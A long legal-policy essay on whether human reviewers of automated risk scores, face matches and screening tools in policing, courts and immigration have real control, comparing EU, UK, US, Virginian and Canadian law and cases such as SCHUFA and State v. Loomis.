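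*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) also discusses liability without control. It examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

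Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The display showing which station controlled the steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but kept the navigation system and set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a revised version. A police force could similarly respond to a false match by disciplining the officer who made the arrest and leaving the software and its match threshold unchanged.

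Chiodo and colleagues argue that many failures are beyond the control of the person in the loop, and that the law should not make that person a scapegoat. Wagner points to EU aviation rules as a better model. Those rules call for a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines humanwashing, which it compares to "greenwashing", as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system as favourably as possible while not mentioning its weaknesses. The paper suggests asking what effect the person has on the decision and whether any evidence demonstrates it. If there is no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

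Their argument is general and includes no case from courts, policing or borders, but the test is easy to apply there. Alex Norris told Parliament that asylum officials must still read all the evidence, which describes a duty. Passing the test would take evidence of what officials do after reading an AI summary, such as how often they find something in the transcript that the summary missed. However, the test would be too narrow if it counted only changed outcomes, because an official who explains a refusal well has done something for the applicant even if the refusal stands.

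### Someone to question

One reply to these criticisms is that even a weak reviewer gives the affected person somebody to question. Crootof and colleagues observe that society has developed ways of questioning human decision-makers and finding errors in their reasoning, whereas an algorithm's failures can be hard to identify afterwards. The detained man's lawyer can ask the duty officer whether she knew about the hospital and why she didn't call. If she answers that she had 20 minutes and no power to release him, that helps his case and exposes the rule that caused the problem.

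The reply is weaker when the official knows nothing useful. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell people that the system has no other option. Officials may also give reasons they thought of after the decision, sometimes without realising it. And a name on a form can draw complaints away from the people with real control, as happened with the captain of the McCain. A detention order that named the duty officer could also name whoever set the score's threshold and wrote the rule on releases, so the man's lawyer could question them as well.

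## When the law treats a decision as made by a machine

The duty officer in the invented detention case signed the order, but she had 20 minutes for the file and no power to release a man with a high score. Her signature may not make the decision hers in law. Data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if it has legal or similarly significant effects on somebody and no person is meaningfully involved in it. An agency owes extra protection to the people affected by such decisions, so whether it owes this protection depends on how much human involvement counts as meaningful.

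### Two EU rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. Immigration authorities have no contract with asylum seekers, and consent means little if applicants who refuse it are denied a visa, so in practice the authorities need a law authorising such decisions. For example, an EU regulation allows the ETIAS central system to issue travel authorisations, which have legal effect, without an official taking part.

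Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors, prisons and criminal courts when they deal with crime, criminal penalties or threats to public security. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or health.

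Whether the GDPR or the directive applies depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. The GDPR applies when a border guard checks whether a traveller meets the entry conditions, but the directive applies when the same guard investigates people smuggling. Immigration detention usually falls under the GDPR because it is an administrative measure, while detention before a criminal trial falls under the directive.

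Neither law defines "solely". The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

### When the score is the decision

Those guidelines concern the official at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier step, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

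The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include working out a probability. The calculation was automated profiling, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

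Much of this also applies to a police or detention score. A risk score is also a probability, and detention is far more serious than a refused loan. The directive's wording is close to Article 22's, and it would be odd to read "decision" more narrowly where a person's liberty is at stake. But the Court ruled on credit scores under the GDPR, and a police force could argue that the ruling is limited to that context.

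The hard part is showing that an official draws strongly on the score. A high score almost entirely determines the duty officer's decision, so the SCHUFA reasoning fits her well. It fits much less well for a judge who receives PSA scores without a recommendation and hears from both lawyers. Suppose that judge detains 95 of every 100 defendants with the top score. A similar pattern persuaded the Court in SCHUFA, but the judge has also read the criminal record behind the score and might have detained most of those defendants without seeing the score.

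The German court's finding was about poor scores. By analogy, a judge who almost never releases anyone with a high risk score could be drawing strongly on the high scores, even if the judge also often detains people with low ones. An overall rate of agreement between the judge's decisions and the scores would not show this.

The gap that concerned the Court is also narrower when the police run the tool themselves, because the same authority holds the formula and makes the decision. The gap widens again if a company keeps the formula secret, as the maker of COMPAS largely does.

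If a court extended SCHUFA to detention scores, police could keep using them only under a law that authorises the scoring and gives people at least a right to human intervention. That would be a real change in a country where a police force had adopted its tool without asking parliament.

The SCHUFA ruling also helps with the question ETIAS raised, whether selecting the applicants whom officials may refuse is itself a decision. The ruling is hard to apply to a hit on a risk indicator, because nobody can yet know whether such hits usually lead to refusal. A confirmed entry ban does lead to refusal, but the regulation requires that result. EU law already authorises the screening in both cases, so calling it a decision would change little for the applicant.

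### The Digital Omnibus has not changed Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the Commission wants to abandon the ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the proposed changes to the necessity test and the contract exception.

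The change may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions no change to Article 22. On 24 November negotiations still could not begin because the European Parliament had not adopted a position, so Article 22 remains unchanged. Even if adopted, a wider contract exception would have little effect on police or immigration authorities, because their decisions about people aren't based on contracts.

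### Britain replaces the ban with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles do not apply retroactively.

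Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Agencies may now take such decisions if they give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A visa system that refused people automatically because of their salary and travel history would once have needed one of the old exceptions. These articles now allow it, although the Home Office would still have to comply with immigration law and the rest of data protection law.

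The same Act added parallel rules for law enforcement to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as sections 50A to 50D. They use the same definition of solely automated but give agencies more room:

| | General rules, including visas and asylum | Law enforcement rules |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that count | Any legal or similarly significant effect | Only adverse effects |
| Sensitive data | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority | Needs explicit consent or legal authority |
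| Exemption from the four safeguards | None in these articles | Yes, for listed reasons, if a person reconsiders the decision afterwards |

An automatic visa grant can therefore count as a significant decision, but an automatic police decision in somebody's favour does not.

The exemption in the last row can leave a person with little protection. Suppose prison software automatically stops a prisoner's visits because it links a visitor to drug smuggling. Normally the prison would have to tell the prisoner about the decision and let him contest it. If that would prejudice the investigation, the prison may withhold all four safeguards, as long as somebody reconsiders the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". That reconsideration must meaningfully involve a person, but it comes after the visits have stopped. The prison has good reasons not to warn a smuggler, but a prisoner who doesn't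 know that software made the link can't correct a mistaken identity.

The intelligence services need even less human involvement to avoid their special rules on automated decisions. Those rules apply only to "entirely automated" processing, which means that no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The rules would not apply if an officer could have intervened but never did.

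Ministers can also decide by regulation whether a type of case counts as having meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to rule out token sign-offs, or to declare that a brief sign-off is sufficient.

### What the ICO would count as meaningful

The Act gives little detail on what meaningful involvement requires, except that anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This requirement addresses part of the concern in SCHUFA, since heavy reliance on a score counts against finding that the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, but it does not make the score itself a decision.

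ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, fills in the detail. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

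The official should meet these criteria in every case, and the organisation should record how the official met them. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. In the earlier example, an agency's software recommends 100 refusals a day and its official can read only 60. Under the draft, the other 40 are solely automated, whether they go out because nobody vetoed them in time or because the official approved them unread.

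The draft also rules out some of what Baum and Laux count as involvement. Designing a system is not enough, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person, and neither is reviewing a decision after it has taken effect. Under the general rules, such a review can serve as one of the safeguards, but it doesn't change whether the original decision was solely automated.

The draft says that software makes no decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept, because the human made that decision in advance. This makes sense for payment cards but is harder to apply to IPIC, the Home Office system that Privacy International has complained about, which runs on what the Home Office calls "business rules". If each rule is simple but there are many of them, somebody has to judge whether the staff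 who wrote them decided each migrant's case in advance or only designed a system. In the first case, the output falls outside the rules on automated decisions; in the second, the caseworker's involvement is essential. The draft also says that a decision involves evaluating or analysing personal information, which points towards the second reading if the rules together weigh up a person's circumstances.

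The American privacy group EPIC (2026) told the ICO in June that the guidance leaves "a massive loophole", because a human could press a button while the software makes every decision that matters. This overstates the problem with the guidance as written, since someone who only presses a button would fail most of the ICO's criteria. The criticism applies better to enforcement, because the agency assesses its own reviewers first, and an applicant who receives a letter with an official's name on it can't easily tell whether that official read the file.

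The guidance was still a draft in June 2026 and covers the general rules, not those for the police, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It will inform a statutory code of practice, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described as "forthcoming" on 9 November. ICO's police guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, predates the new Act but sets a similar standard. Somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision must carefully analyse all the data.

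### The American test: a principal basis

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Biden administration's guidance already used this test.

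The wording is broader than "solely" because an output can be *a* principal basis even if an officer also weighs other evidence. Vought adds that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The memorandum presumes that many policing and immigration tools are high-impact when their output is a principal basis for a decision. These tools include face recognition, predictions of reoffending, tools for bail and parole decisions, and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay.

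An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it and assess its likely effects, with an internal review by someone who did not help develop it. It must then monitor the tool, train the staff who operate it and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. A senior official may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt.

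The memorandum binds only federal executive agencies, so it does not cover a county court that uses the PSA or a city police force with face recognition cameras. It exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules and leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. It creates no rights for the public, so a detained migrant cannot go to court simply because an agency ignored it.

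An agency may decide that a tool on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact. An official must put the reasons in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification as far as the law and government policy allow. According to Vought's footnotes, this can happen when a tool is part of a high-impact process but its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

### Homeland Security's downgrades

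The Department of Homeland Security used this route in the 2026 update to its public list of AI tools. The update came out in July, about three months late, and covers more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version and found that the department had downgraded several uses.

Customs and Border Protection changed the status of one tool it used, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason in the inventory and deleted the risk management details it had already entered. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, objecting that the agency gave the least explanation for the decision that most needed one. The omission also seems inconsistent with the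 duty to publish a justification, unless the department published one elsewhere.

The department did explain why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when screening visa applications and which uses face recognition to detect fraud. It said the output was not a principal basis for any decision and that the tool worked as an advanced search function.

That could well be right when an officer uses the tool to find an applicant's earlier forms and then reads them, because the forms are the basis for the decision. But if face recognition suggests that the applicant once applied under another name, and the officer refuses the visa for fraud, the match looks like a principal basis, even though the officer found it by searching. Calling the tool a search function does not settle its legal status, because it can be used in both ways.

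Some changes did not involve a claim about the officer's role. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate tool back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the required practices, although the department's own entry gives September 2025 as the date it became operational. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine became high-impact, but the department marked its appeal process "not applicable". Bowman criticised this because the tool's use could lead to somebody being refused travel or detained.

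### What an agency gains by pointing to a reviewer

All these rules give an agency a reason to say that a person decides, but the advantage of saying so varies. Article 11 requires a law authorising an EU police force's decisions if they are solely automated, but not if an officer is meaningfully involved. The advantage is now smaller in Britain, where an agency that admits its decisions are automated can usually keep making them if it provides the four safeguards. To avoid the American memorandum's requirements, an agency has to say that the tool's output matters little, because human oversight alone is not enough. The easiest way to say so is to point to an officer who looks at the output and decides.

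Under the British rules, someone whom software openly refuses may demand human intervention and contest the decision. Someone whose refusal an official approved without real scrutiny has the same rights in theory, but must first show that the official's involvement was not meaningful. If the agency insists that it was, this applicant may, perversely, be worse off than one whose case no official touched, leaving aside any ordinary right of appeal.

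Some indirect evidence suggests that organisations respond to these incentives. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" rather than automated decision-making. The ICO infers from this that real automated decision-making is uncommon because people remain involved. In a government survey it cites, 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked its output, but only 67% reported significant checking. These are organisations' own accounts, and they cover far more than policing and borders. They are equally consistent with careful human review and with labels chosen to avoid the rules on automated decision-making.

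The agencies reply that advising on a decision is different from making it. A police database of criminal records informs thousands of decisions but doesn't make them. If every tool that informed an official counted as a decision-maker, agencies would have to assess even search engines, and a right to human intervention would add little where a human had already considered the case properly. This is a good argument for having a threshold. The PSA, as APPR describes it, is an example of an advisory tool.

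Whether a tool is advisory depends on what officials do with it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number, but the way lenders treated people with poor scores counted against it. A police force that makes the same argument would need evidence about how its own officers use the scores, including what happens when they disagree with a high one. The duty officer's force could produce her job description, which gives her the power to decide, but it would also have to produce the rule that stops her from releasing anyone with a high score after her supervisor has gone home.

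## What the law requires of the person who decides or reviews

Under data protection law, the main question is whether a person took part in a decision. Other laws treat that involvement as given and set out what the person must be able to do. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places duties on providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed, and a deployer is one that uses it. A police force that buys a risk tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both.

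### Five abilities

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include much of the AI that police, courts and immigration authorities use to assess people. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These requirements are demanding, as the duty officer's role in the invented detention case shows.

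The person who decides or reviews must understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to monitor it for malfunctions. Suppose the system counts missed hearings but has no field for the reason. If the provider explains this, the reviewer knows to check whether, for example, the person was in hospital. Malfunctions are harder to spot. If a database fault doubled everybody's missed hearings, each file would still look plausible, and only somebody comparing many files would notice.

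She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. The wording requires only awareness, so a provider might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Yet even experts are prone to the bias. A randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, cited in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

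The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. On the Boone grid, for example, most defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 out of 6 are not arrested again, even though the score sounds like near-certain rearrest.

The person who decides or reviews must be free to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or not to use the system at all. The duty officer can't do this for a man with a high score. Her software may well let her enter a different decision. If it does, the provider has met its obligation, and the obstacle is the force's own rule about supervisors.

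Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system or stop it safely. This requirement suits e-gates better than risk scores. A stopped gate should stay shut, with an officer at a desk nearby. Letting one duty officer switch off a risk-scoring tool that the whole force uses would make little sense, and the words "as appropriate" allow someone else to hold that power.

Chatham House adds a condition that is not among the five, concerning what information the official has from sources other than the AI. An officer who sees only a score has no reason to override it, even if free to do so.

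### What the deployer must provide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The duty officer's force seems not to have given her the necessary authority. If the force says her supervisor is the overseer, then nobody is overseeing the tool once the supervisor has gone home.

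"Support" might reasonably include time, since the officer's caseload leaves her none to check a story with a hospital. But the Act sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The force would argue that this freedom lets it decide how many officers work on a Friday night.

Data protection law requires a person in the loop. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring someone on the loop, who can also correct the work of the official in the loop. One person may hold both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem. A duty officer is badly placed to notice that she agrees with the tool too often. A colleague who reviews a month of her files could notice it, but too late to help anyone already detained.

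### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second checker catches more false matches when working independently. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, two working independently would both confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to go along with it, the figure moves back towards one in ten. Requiring both to agree also means losing more true matches. If each checker wrongly rejects one true match in ten, two working independently would lose 19 in every hundred, rather than ten.

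The rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception could remove most of the protection, because those sectors have the most obvious uses for the technology. It is easiest to justify in the street, where a wanted person can walk away in seconds, and hardest to justify when an officer searches last week's CCTV. Article 26 separately requires police to obtain authorisation for that kind of targeted search, in advance or within 48 hours, with some exceptions. Authorising the search does not involve checking whether the match is right.

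A country that uses the exception may be left with only one check, similar to the single individual re-examination that the EU's Court of Justice requires for a hit in passenger records. The rule also does not cover ordinary e-gates, because confirming that a traveller matches her own passport is verification, which the Act treats separately from identification.

### Which tools count as high-risk

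The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* give examples of how the Commission reads that list:

| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Score for a detained young suspect's likelihood of reoffending | High-risk |
| Reoffending score for a criminal court, prison or probation officer | High-risk |
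| Ranking of visa applicants by predicted overstay | High-risk |
| Live face recognition that identifies people at a border crossing | High-risk |
| Forecast of where burglaries will happen, with no link to individuals | Not high-risk |
| Number plate reader looking for particular vehicles | Not high-risk |
| Software that pre-sorts convictions and reports into a case file | Exempt as preparatory |
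| Neutral summary of an asylum interview | Exempt as preparatory |

In the example of the young suspect, the tool is high-risk even though the police weigh its score with other information and make the final decision themselves. An agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk category just by showing that an official makes the final decision. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks also doesn't cover tools that profile people, so it excludes nearly every individual risk score.

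The exemption is harder to judge for software that summarizes asylum interviews. The European Commission would withdraw it if the software assessed credibility, added things the applicant did not say, or linked the account to the legal test for asylum. The Commission asks for neutral summaries, but any summary leaves things out, and leaving out a detail can damage a claim as much as making one up.

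The Act leaves a larger gap for simple tools, because it covers only software that infers how to produce its output. In one of its examples, the Commission places a rules engine outside that definition. A European version of the Home Office's IPIC, which uses "business rules", might therefore fall outside Article 14. The PSA is harder to classify, because researchers derived its points from past cases but staff now only add them up.

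Another of the Commission's examples partly closes the gap. In it, AI works out which groups overstay, and a rules engine applies the result to named travellers. The combination is high-risk, even though neither part would be on its own. ETIAS could fall into this category if officials used AI to derive its risk indicators.

### The duties start in December 2027

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not change Article 14 or Article 26. The main reasons for the delay were late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the standard on human oversight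 was still a working draft early in the year, so providers lacked an agreed account of what "effective" means in practice.

Many tools will have longer to comply. If a public authority's tool is on the market or in use before December 2027, the authority and the provider have until 2 August 2030, unless the provider significantly changes the design before then. A police force could adopt a risk tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years without an overseer who meets the requirements of Article 26. A new model that first goes on sale in January 2028 must comply immediately. AI components of the EU's large border databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

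The same regulation weakened a general duty on staff training. Organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they must only take measures to support it and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This fits poorly with Article 26, which requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, bans on individual crime prediction and on police use of live biometric identification in public places have applied since February 2025. Both bans have limits. The ban on crime prediction, for instance, applies to assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits. A score for a convicted offender can fall outside the ban because verifiable facts link that person to a crime.

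### Loomis and the sentencing judge

American law has no equivalent of Article 14 for courts. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer of COMPAS kept its formula secret.

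He lost, but the court limited how judges may use a score. A judge may consider it when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score must never be the deciding factor in a decision about community supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

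The two questions are hard to separate because, for many defendants, whether to imprison them depends mostly on whether they can live safely in the community. A judge could read the score, conclude that supervision would fail, and justify a prison sentence entirely with reasons found elsewhere in the file. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that the score had only reinforced his view. He may have been right, but nobody else could check, and a judge can't easily know what he would have thought without seeing the score.

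The court also required written warnings in any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. They tell the judge that:

- the company's claim of trade secrecy hides how the tool weighs its factors;
- scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
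- its makers designed it for decisions by corrections departments after sentencing.

This resembles two of the abilities Article 14 lists, understanding the tool's limits and interpreting its output. But the warnings give the judge reasons to doubt a score without indicating how much to doubt it. A judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority defendants still doesn't know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

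### Virginia reserves the decision

In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a short statute, broader in scope, on AI-based tools in criminal justice. It covers decisions about pretrial detention and release, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, correctional supervision and rehabilitation. The judicial officer or other person responsible for each decision must make it, and a human decision-maker must be involved in every one. Defendants may challenge a tool's recommendation or prediction in any way the law otherwise permits.

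Virginia's statute requires a human to be involved in the decision, so a prison there couldn't let software revoke parole by itself. But it doesn't require that person to have the competence, training, authority and support listed in Article 26, so a magistrate who spends thirty seconds on a file is arguably still "involved". *Loomis* is narrower, since it concerns one kind of tool at sentencing in one state, but it gives a defendant more to argue with because the judge must state independent reasons for the sentence.

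### Canada ties the human role to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, including the immigration department, but not to criminal courts. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support an administrative decision. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, ranging from level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

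At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points in the process and a person must make the final decision. Other duties, such as expert review of the system and explanations for the people affected, also increase with the level.

This approach directs officials' time to where mistakes do most harm, but the boundary between levels II and III creates a difficulty. Level III, which requires a person to make the final decision, begins just above half of the maximum score, and a department that takes enough precautions can deduct 15% from its result. With this deduction, a system that scores 55% falls below 50%, to level II, and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. That is defensible if the precautions really reduce the danger, but good documentation and consultation would not help an applicant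 whose unusual case needs somebody to read it.

The department also fills in its own questionnaire, and the result depends heavily on what it considers reversible. Refusing a visitor visa is irreversible if the applicant misses a funeral as a result, even though it looks reversible because they can apply again.

### Review after a challenge

An official who reviews a challenged decision, unlike the one who made it, starts with a complaint and often has evidence that the first official never saw. The right to human intervention in a solely automated decision is one route to such a review, while appeals and court challenges also cover decisions that people made. How much a review can achieve depends on who carries it out, what they can see and what they have the power to change.

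A reviewer should consider the case afresh, which is harder if they use the same software as the original decision-maker. Annex III covers AI that assists with asylum, visa and residence applications and with complaints about the decisions. If a tool flags a discrepancy in an asylum seeker's story and then flags it again for the official handling the complaint, the second flag may look like confirmation, but it adds no new evidence.

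The reviewer also needs to see how the tool works. Loomis could check his answers to the COMPAS questions and his criminal record, so he could have corrected a wrong input, but he couldn't contest how the formula weighed it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The Wisconsin court treated this secrecy as a reason for caution. A Dutch court counted similar secrecy against the government in a case about software that selected people for welfare fraud investigations. Chatham House reports that the court could not assess whether the intrusion was justified without independently verifiable information about the system, and found a violation of the right to privacy. The court found this violation even though the software made no final decision.

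The person who decides or reviews a case can't always change the automated output behind the decision. Under the ETIAS rules, an applicant appeals in the member state that refused the application, but the Central Unit at Frontex sets the risk indicators. A national court can overturn the refusal but can't change the indicator. In the earlier example, 400 travellers from one group trigger a hit and officials refuse 40. If ten of those refused appeal and five win, 35 refusals stand, and the indicator will flag the next 400 in the same way. An applicant refused because of an entry ban has to get the ban itself removed.

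The American immigration service ICE has used a risk assessment tool since 2013 to help decide whether to detain people before their hearings. Researchers cited by Chatham House found that officials had changed the tool's variables and weightings to suit the policy at the time, until it could in effect no longer recommend against detention. A judge who released one detainee would not have changed those settings for anyone else.

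### Whether the duties produce a capable overseer

All these rules describe a person who can do the job, but none can ensure that such a person is on shift. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that Article 14 requires an ability that regulators have no good way to observe. They can check that a force appointed an overseer and held a training course, but those records don't show whether the overseer would override a bad score. He adds that this ability declines when the system works well, because someone who rarely meets an error gets little practice at finding one.

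The legal scholar Melanie Fink worries that liability will fall on the overseer. The duty officer's personnel file, for example, would record that she understood the tool's limits, knew about automation bias and had authority to override. When the detention proved wrong, each entry the force had made would strengthen the case that the mistake was hers. The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual overseers. But it lets each member state decide how far to fine public authorities, so a police force may face no fine at all, and nothing in Article 14 stops the force from disciplining her. In 2025 the EU also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove claims about harm from AI.

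The opposing view rests on the word "effectively". Baum and Laux read the Act as requiring that the person be actually prepared and able to intervene, not just put in the right position. Bauer reads it similarly, and notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines a system stays high-risk if the person added to it can't overturn its output. On this reading, the duty officer's signature is evidence of a breach by her employer, because the force made her responsible for a tool she had no power to contradict.

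That seems the better reading of the text, and it answers part of Fink's worry, since it gives the officer a legal argument against the force. It does not answer Bauer's, because the officer can win that argument on the basis of a written rule about supervisors. If the force repealed the rule but kept giving her 24 files a shift, she would have full authority on paper but still couldn't use it. To show this, a regulator would need her workload, the time she spent on each file and her record of overrides.

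## Judges who can depart from a risk score

Many American judges receive a risk score before trial or at sentencing and may reject it. They have this freedom partly so that they can catch the tool's mistakes, but they can also add their own. A record of their overrides would show how often they departed from the score, though not whether they were right to do so.

### Facts outside the formula

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what can influence a prediction into three parts. A risk tool uses only the recorded facts, which they call X. The judge has X and also U, the relevant facts that nobody entered as data, such as the hospital records in the duty officer's case. The third part is noise, or cues with little or no bearing on risk, such as the judge's tiredness.

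A judge who overrides a risk score because of relevant information the tool lacks can correct its errors, but an override based on factors unrelated to risk is no better than a guess. Judges may also weigh the recorded facts differently from the formula, which could make their decisions better or worse.

Both U and noise seem to matter in practice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and looked for simple rules that would reproduce each magistrate's rulings from court data. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings fitted none of the rules that worked well. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings, and each one was explained by an error in the data, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data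 left out. A tool that used the same database would have missed all of these explanations.

But the outcome also depended on which magistrate was on duty, which has no bearing on a defendant's risk. A single magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect honest differences in caution.

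### When overrides reduce errors

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, a judge's overrides of a tool's yes-or-no predictions help only when more than half of them are right. Suppose a tool is wrong about 300 of 1,000 defendants, and a judge overrides 180 of its predictions. The judge accepts the other 820, so they don't affect the comparison. Each override either corrects an error or introduces one. If 100 overrides are right, the judge removes 100 errors and adds 80, which leaves 280. If only 80 are right, the total rises to 320.

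This tool is right 70% of the time, so a judge who overrode it in randomly chosen cases would be right in only 30% of them. The more accurate the tool is, the better a judge has to be at finding its mistakes for overrides to improve on it.

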